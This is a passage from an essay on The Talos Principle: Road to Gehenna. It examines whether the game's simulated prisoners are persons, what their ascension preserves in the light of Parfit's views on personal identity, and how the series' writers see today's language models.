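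The last step is also weaker than it looks. A thinking machine would show that matter can be enough for a mind, but human minds might still have come about in some other way. Straton replies that "even the most faithful philosopher cannot live without his blood". This shows that a human mind depends on a body, but someone who believes in souls can accept that the mind needs a body, as a pianist needs a piano. Still, Straton concludes only that a man may be seen as a machine, which is reasonable if he is right about Talos.

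A school essay assignment on another terminal supports him better than the myth does. Playtesting Philosophy, an online study of the base game, reprints the assignment, in which you discover that you are a machine made in a lab, with the same abilities you always thought you had. Someone who learned this about herself would be unlikely to conclude that she had never felt anything. She could reason from her own case instead of from Talos. Nobody has made that discovery, so the premise is still an assumption, but the assignment makes it much easier to take seriously.

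Jonas Kyratzes told Cane and Rinse that the principle is about philosophical materialism, the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. In Digitally Downloaded's *Q & A*, he said the games are built on artificial intelligence as a way to discuss "what it means that we are biological machines". The argument is therefore meant to show something about humans. It can't establish that Gehenna's prisoners are persons, because it assumes that at least one machine is a person.

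### Failing the test

The Process selected for minds that could solve puzzles and then disobey. Drennan says in one of her recordings that intelligence means questioning the assumptions you're given. Elohim admits to the android on the tower that defying him was the last test, which none of the prisoners passed.

Minds failed for very different reasons, some of which Playtesting Philosophy infers from the epitaphs and messages in the base game. Samsara couldn't solve the puzzles. Sheep could, but self-doubt crippled it at the top of the tower. A believer called 1w/Faith lost its faith. D0G, who later appears in Gehenna, opted out because he despised the simulation. If the study is right, this is the motive missing from the note about his position.

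None of this suggests that the prisoners had no minds, since despising a test requires one. Drennan was choosing an heir for humanity, and someone could be unsuitable for that role and still be a person.

Passing also proves less than it seems to. The blog post *Road to Elysium*, which covers the whole series, points out the paradox that the android's true purpose is to rebel. A mind that climbs the tower defies Elohim, but Drennan built the place to make it do that.

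In the gardens, a mind might have behaved like a human because the Process favoured minds that did. Gehenna offers a different kind of evidence, because the prisoners go on behaving like humans on the board, where nobody is selecting them. They make friends and art, quarrel over moderation, and become so attached to their life together that some don't want to leave it.

Milton's quiz in the base game offers five descriptions of a person: a human being, a citizen, a rational animal, a problem-solving system and a being of negative entropy (roughly, something that keeps itself in order while its surroundings become more disordered). Playtesting Philosophy notes that the android can't be a citizen, since it has no society to belong to. The prisoners do have a society, with rulers, ranks and an outcast.

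John Locke's older definition of a person is a thinking being that can regard itself as the same self at different times. MAC has to remember a great deal of Jefferson Goldboom to write the 125th instalment, and Admin remembers when Gehenna was empty. By this definition too, both are persons, provided that they think at all.

### Could the posts be empty?

A program might write everything the prisoners write and feel nothing. Playtesting Philosophy shows how simple the code behind a convincing character can be. When the player answers one of Milton's questions, the game stores a label that later triggers a line in which Milton seems to remember the answer. Milton also gives every player the same psychological profile, the only one in the game's files. Playtesting Philosophy reports that it still felt natural to treat Milton as a person after reading the code.

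The prisoners' posts are scripted too, so the prisoners are not persons in the real world. Whether they are persons within the fiction is harder to answer, because there they are supposed to be more than scripts. Even there, the members of the board have reason to be careful in judging this, because Lamb steered them without their knowing. They also learned about humanity from its writings, so they could have learned to write about loneliness without ever being lonely.

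In 1950, Alan Turing answered this kind of objection by pointing out that nobody can observe anyone else's thoughts, and that people politely assume others have them. His reply is good but incomplete, because you also know that other people have brains like yours and came into the world the same way, and neither is true of MAC.

In a later conversation, Milton asks what consciousness is made of, and the possible answers are neurons, the soul, something non-physical, or some complex physical system. The disagreement about the prisoners depends on this question. If consciousness requires neurons, they only appear to have experiences, but if a complex enough system is sufficient, they may well be conscious. Their posts about cats can't settle which view is right, however many they write.

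Uriel doesn't need to decide whether the prisoners are persons before he rescues them. Rescuing seventeen programs that feel nothing would waste his time and leave nobody mourning Gehenna, but seventeen persons left to the wipe would die. Even a modest chance that they are persons justifies the work. However, the same reasoning applies to the minds in the archives, including Samsara and Sheep, and Elohim sent nobody for them.

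### What arrives at the other end

Accounts differ on what ascension does. One widely read plot summary describes it as uploading the prisoners' knowledge and memories into the base game's protagonist. The critic at Electron Dance thought the prisoners seemed to be moving to the same hardware as the protagonist, and wondered whether they would stay independent in one body or become "an amalgamation". Whether a prisoner survives may depend on which description is right, because memories can be transferred without the mind that had them.

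The best outcome would be seventeen separate minds sharing a robot with its original occupant. The series has a loose precedent. In the base game, the player can agree to take Milton along when leaving the simulation, and according to the fan-written wiki TV Tropes, every robot in the sequel carries both Milton and Elohim. The shortage of places in Gehenna's transfer also fits this outcome, since it suggests that each mind needs its own space.

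It would be an odd life, though. Eighteen minds would share one body, and most would have to watch while someone else controlled it. They could set up another message board, but they would then be talking by text again inside a machine they couldn't leave, and they might well wonder how this differed from the imprisonment Uriel had rescued them from.

If the minds merge, it's much less clear that anyone survives. The philosopher Derek Parfit discusses similar cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), though the game's writers don't draw the comparison.

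Parfit imagined surgeons putting each half of your brain into a new body, so that two people wake up who both remember your life and have your character. You can't be both of them, because they are two people, and there's no reason to think you are one rather than the other. Yet it would be strange to call this dying, since transplanting either half alone would have counted as survival. Parfit concluded that what matters is whether someone in the future has the right connections to your memories, intentions and character, even if that person isn't you. These connections can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

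Parfit also imagined two people fusing into one. The new person would remember both lives and keep the traits that were compatible, while conflicting traits would weaken or cancel out. He compared fusions to marriages, which can be great successes or disasters. Someone who fused with a person very similar to her would keep most of what she cared about.

Gehenna's prisoners are quite different from one another. A mind made from all of them and the android would remember both writing *Jefferson Goldboom* and praising it, and both banishing Spider and being Spider. Orc's belligerence would probably not survive being merged with seventeen other minds. On Parfit's view, merging isn't simply death, but it might preserve rather little of any one prisoner.

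Their friendships would fare even worse, because friendship requires two separate minds. A merger would preserve the prisoners' memories of life on the board but end that life, which may be the best evidence that they are persons.

If the prisoners' minds merged, Admin's request to erase the evidence of his manipulation would also be pointless if he took the last place, because the others would find it among their own memories. This is slight evidence that the writers intended the minds to stay separate, though the request makes sense either way if Admin expects to stay behind.

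In the worst case, ascension saves only a record. The android could consult the prisoners' memories like a library, without anyone experiencing them. Another Kill Screen essay, on the base game, makes a similar point about Cicero, whose writings are among the texts that survive humanity. Reading him brings his thoughts back, but he is still dead, and even that kind of immortality lasts only as long as the text does.

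A complete record of a program is different from a book, however, because someone might be able to run it. Later stories in the series depend on this. In the sequel, the player can bring back Miranda, a robot killed in a laboratory accident, from data left in a machine. In the sequel's expansion, *Road to Elysium*, the player recovers "soul fragments" of another destroyed robot so that her friends can rebuild her. If those two are really back, a stored prisoner may only be dormant until somebody runs her program. But a few memories copied into the android's mind wouldn't be enough to rebuild anyone.

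### Uriel's copy

The player has been a copy of Uriel from the start. The wipe will destroy the original unless someone moved him out of the gardens.

Parfit also imagines a machine that scans you on Earth and builds an exact replica of you on Mars, but the scan damages your heart, and you have a few days to live. You can talk to your replica, who promises to look after your family and finish your book. Parfit argued that having this replica should be nearly as good as surviving, since nearly everything that matters about you will carry on, though most people would find it little comfort.

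If he's right, the choice over the last place also affects a third mind, the original Uriel. Much of him lives on if the copy ascends, but both Uriels end if the copy gives the place to Admin. The copy grows less like the original during the game, though, because he spends it among prisoners the original has never met.

The prisoners may be about to become copies themselves. Computers usually move a file by copying it and then deleting the original. If ascension works that way, a replica of each prisoner arrives outside and the wipe deletes the original. A prisoner who thinks a replica can't be her has no reason to go, while one who agrees with Parfit can treat the transfer as an ordinary rescue.

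If asked what it's like, Uriel could say that he feels like Uriel, but a perfect copy would say the same whether or not the original had survived in it.

### "Jerusalem"

Electron Dance's critic looked for an answer in "Jerusalem", a lost text adventure by a prisoner called The_Blacksmith. It is a complete game inside the expansion. In *Play Jerusalem*, Biro took the text from the expansion's files and rebuilt it in Twine, so people can now play it separately.

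Finishing "Jerusalem" made the critic see the player of *Road to Gehenna* as another Alexandra Drennan, trying to save a dying world. Drennan couldn't save humanity, so she found a way to preserve what it had meant to be human. The critic concluded that the Gehenna community is gone, "but something of them will live on forever".

This is convincing about the community, because even if all seventeen arrive safely as separate minds, the board they built is gone, and so is at least one of the two who could have taken the last place. It is less convincing about the individual prisoners. Drennan had to settle for a legacy because she couldn't move dying people into a computer, but the prisoners are already software, so Uriel may be able to save the people themselves.

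The title has at least two other associations, neither of which shows what happened to the prisoners. Kill Screen's review of the expansion treats Jerusalem as a metaphor for the real world that people enter when they leave a rich but lonely life online. Kyratzes has named William Blake as a major influence, and The_Blacksmith's name probably refers to Los, a hero of Blake's long poem *Jerusalem* and a blacksmith who works at his furnaces to build a city.

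### The later games

*The Talos Principle 2* (2023) follows 1k, the thousandth robot in the city of New Jerusalem. The base game's android, now called Athena, founded the city but has disappeared by the time 1k wakes. The citizens have their own forum, so the city would be an obvious place for the prisoners to appear.

TV Tropes' *Characters / The Talos Principle 2* identifies none of the residents as a former prisoner. It lists a citizen called Doge, whose name is close to D0G's, but compares her to Milton and describes her as the 666th robot born in the city. The page covers only about a dozen characters, so former prisoners could still be among the residents.

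Athena's earliest companions seem more likely to be the freed prisoners, because she activated two of them shortly after she woke, and the three then built the rest. But there were twelve, too few to account for the seventeen who ascend in every ending, and they may have been new minds.

Elohim expected to end with the simulation, but he returns in every robot's head, guiding newcomers through a dream before they wake. If he survived the wipe, or if Athena could rebuild him, the wipe may not have been final for whoever stayed behind in Gehenna either.

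Kyratzes wrote on Reddit in 2024 that the team had chosen an official ending for *Road to Gehenna* because the story needed one to move forward. An official ending would settle who got the last place but not, by itself, whether the minds merged, because the seventeen ascend in all four endings.

*Reawakened* doesn't resolve this either. Its new chapter, which Croteam's launch statement (reposted by TechPowerUp) presents as another story alongside the base game and *Road to Gehenna*, takes place long before anyone needed rescuing. *The Talos Principle III*, due in March 2027, might do more to resolve it, since Verena Kyratzes, who co-wrote the sequel, told Digitally Downloaded that it deals with death and immortality.

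### The writers on today's AI

Hilliard (2026) asked Jonas and Verena Kyratzes for their views on current AI in *The Talos Principle III's Writers On Generative AI*, an August interview for Game Informer. Jonas said that the series uses artificial intelligence to talk about materialism. The robots in the sequel consider themselves fully human, and in its expansion they develop taste buds and work out how to have children. He said they want to be "more human", not post-human. The prisoners were doing something similar on their message board, years before any of them could have had a body.

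Neither writer thinks today's language models are thinking beings. Jonas was cautious about consciousness, saying that language models "aren't necessarily" artificial intelligence in the sense of a conscious being, but he was much firmer that current uses of AI don't actually have to do with intelligence. Verena called language models "incredibly intelligent versions of the autocorrect" on her phone and thought it ludicrous to call them general AI.

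The caution about consciousness is sensible. A language model trained on human writing produces lifelike text, but that text is no better proof of experience than MAC's posts are.

The claim about intelligence is wrong, at least in the ordinary sense of the word. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. The proofs establish that as the grid grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent outgrows any polynomial, whereas the number needed for a similar quantity, the determinant, stays manageable. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Mathematicians had worked on the problem since the late 1970s without solving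 it, so it's hard to argue that solving it takes no intelligence.

Jonas could reply that by intelligence he meant a mind that is aware of what it's doing. But then he would just be repeating his point about consciousness, and the proofs aren't evidence for or against it.
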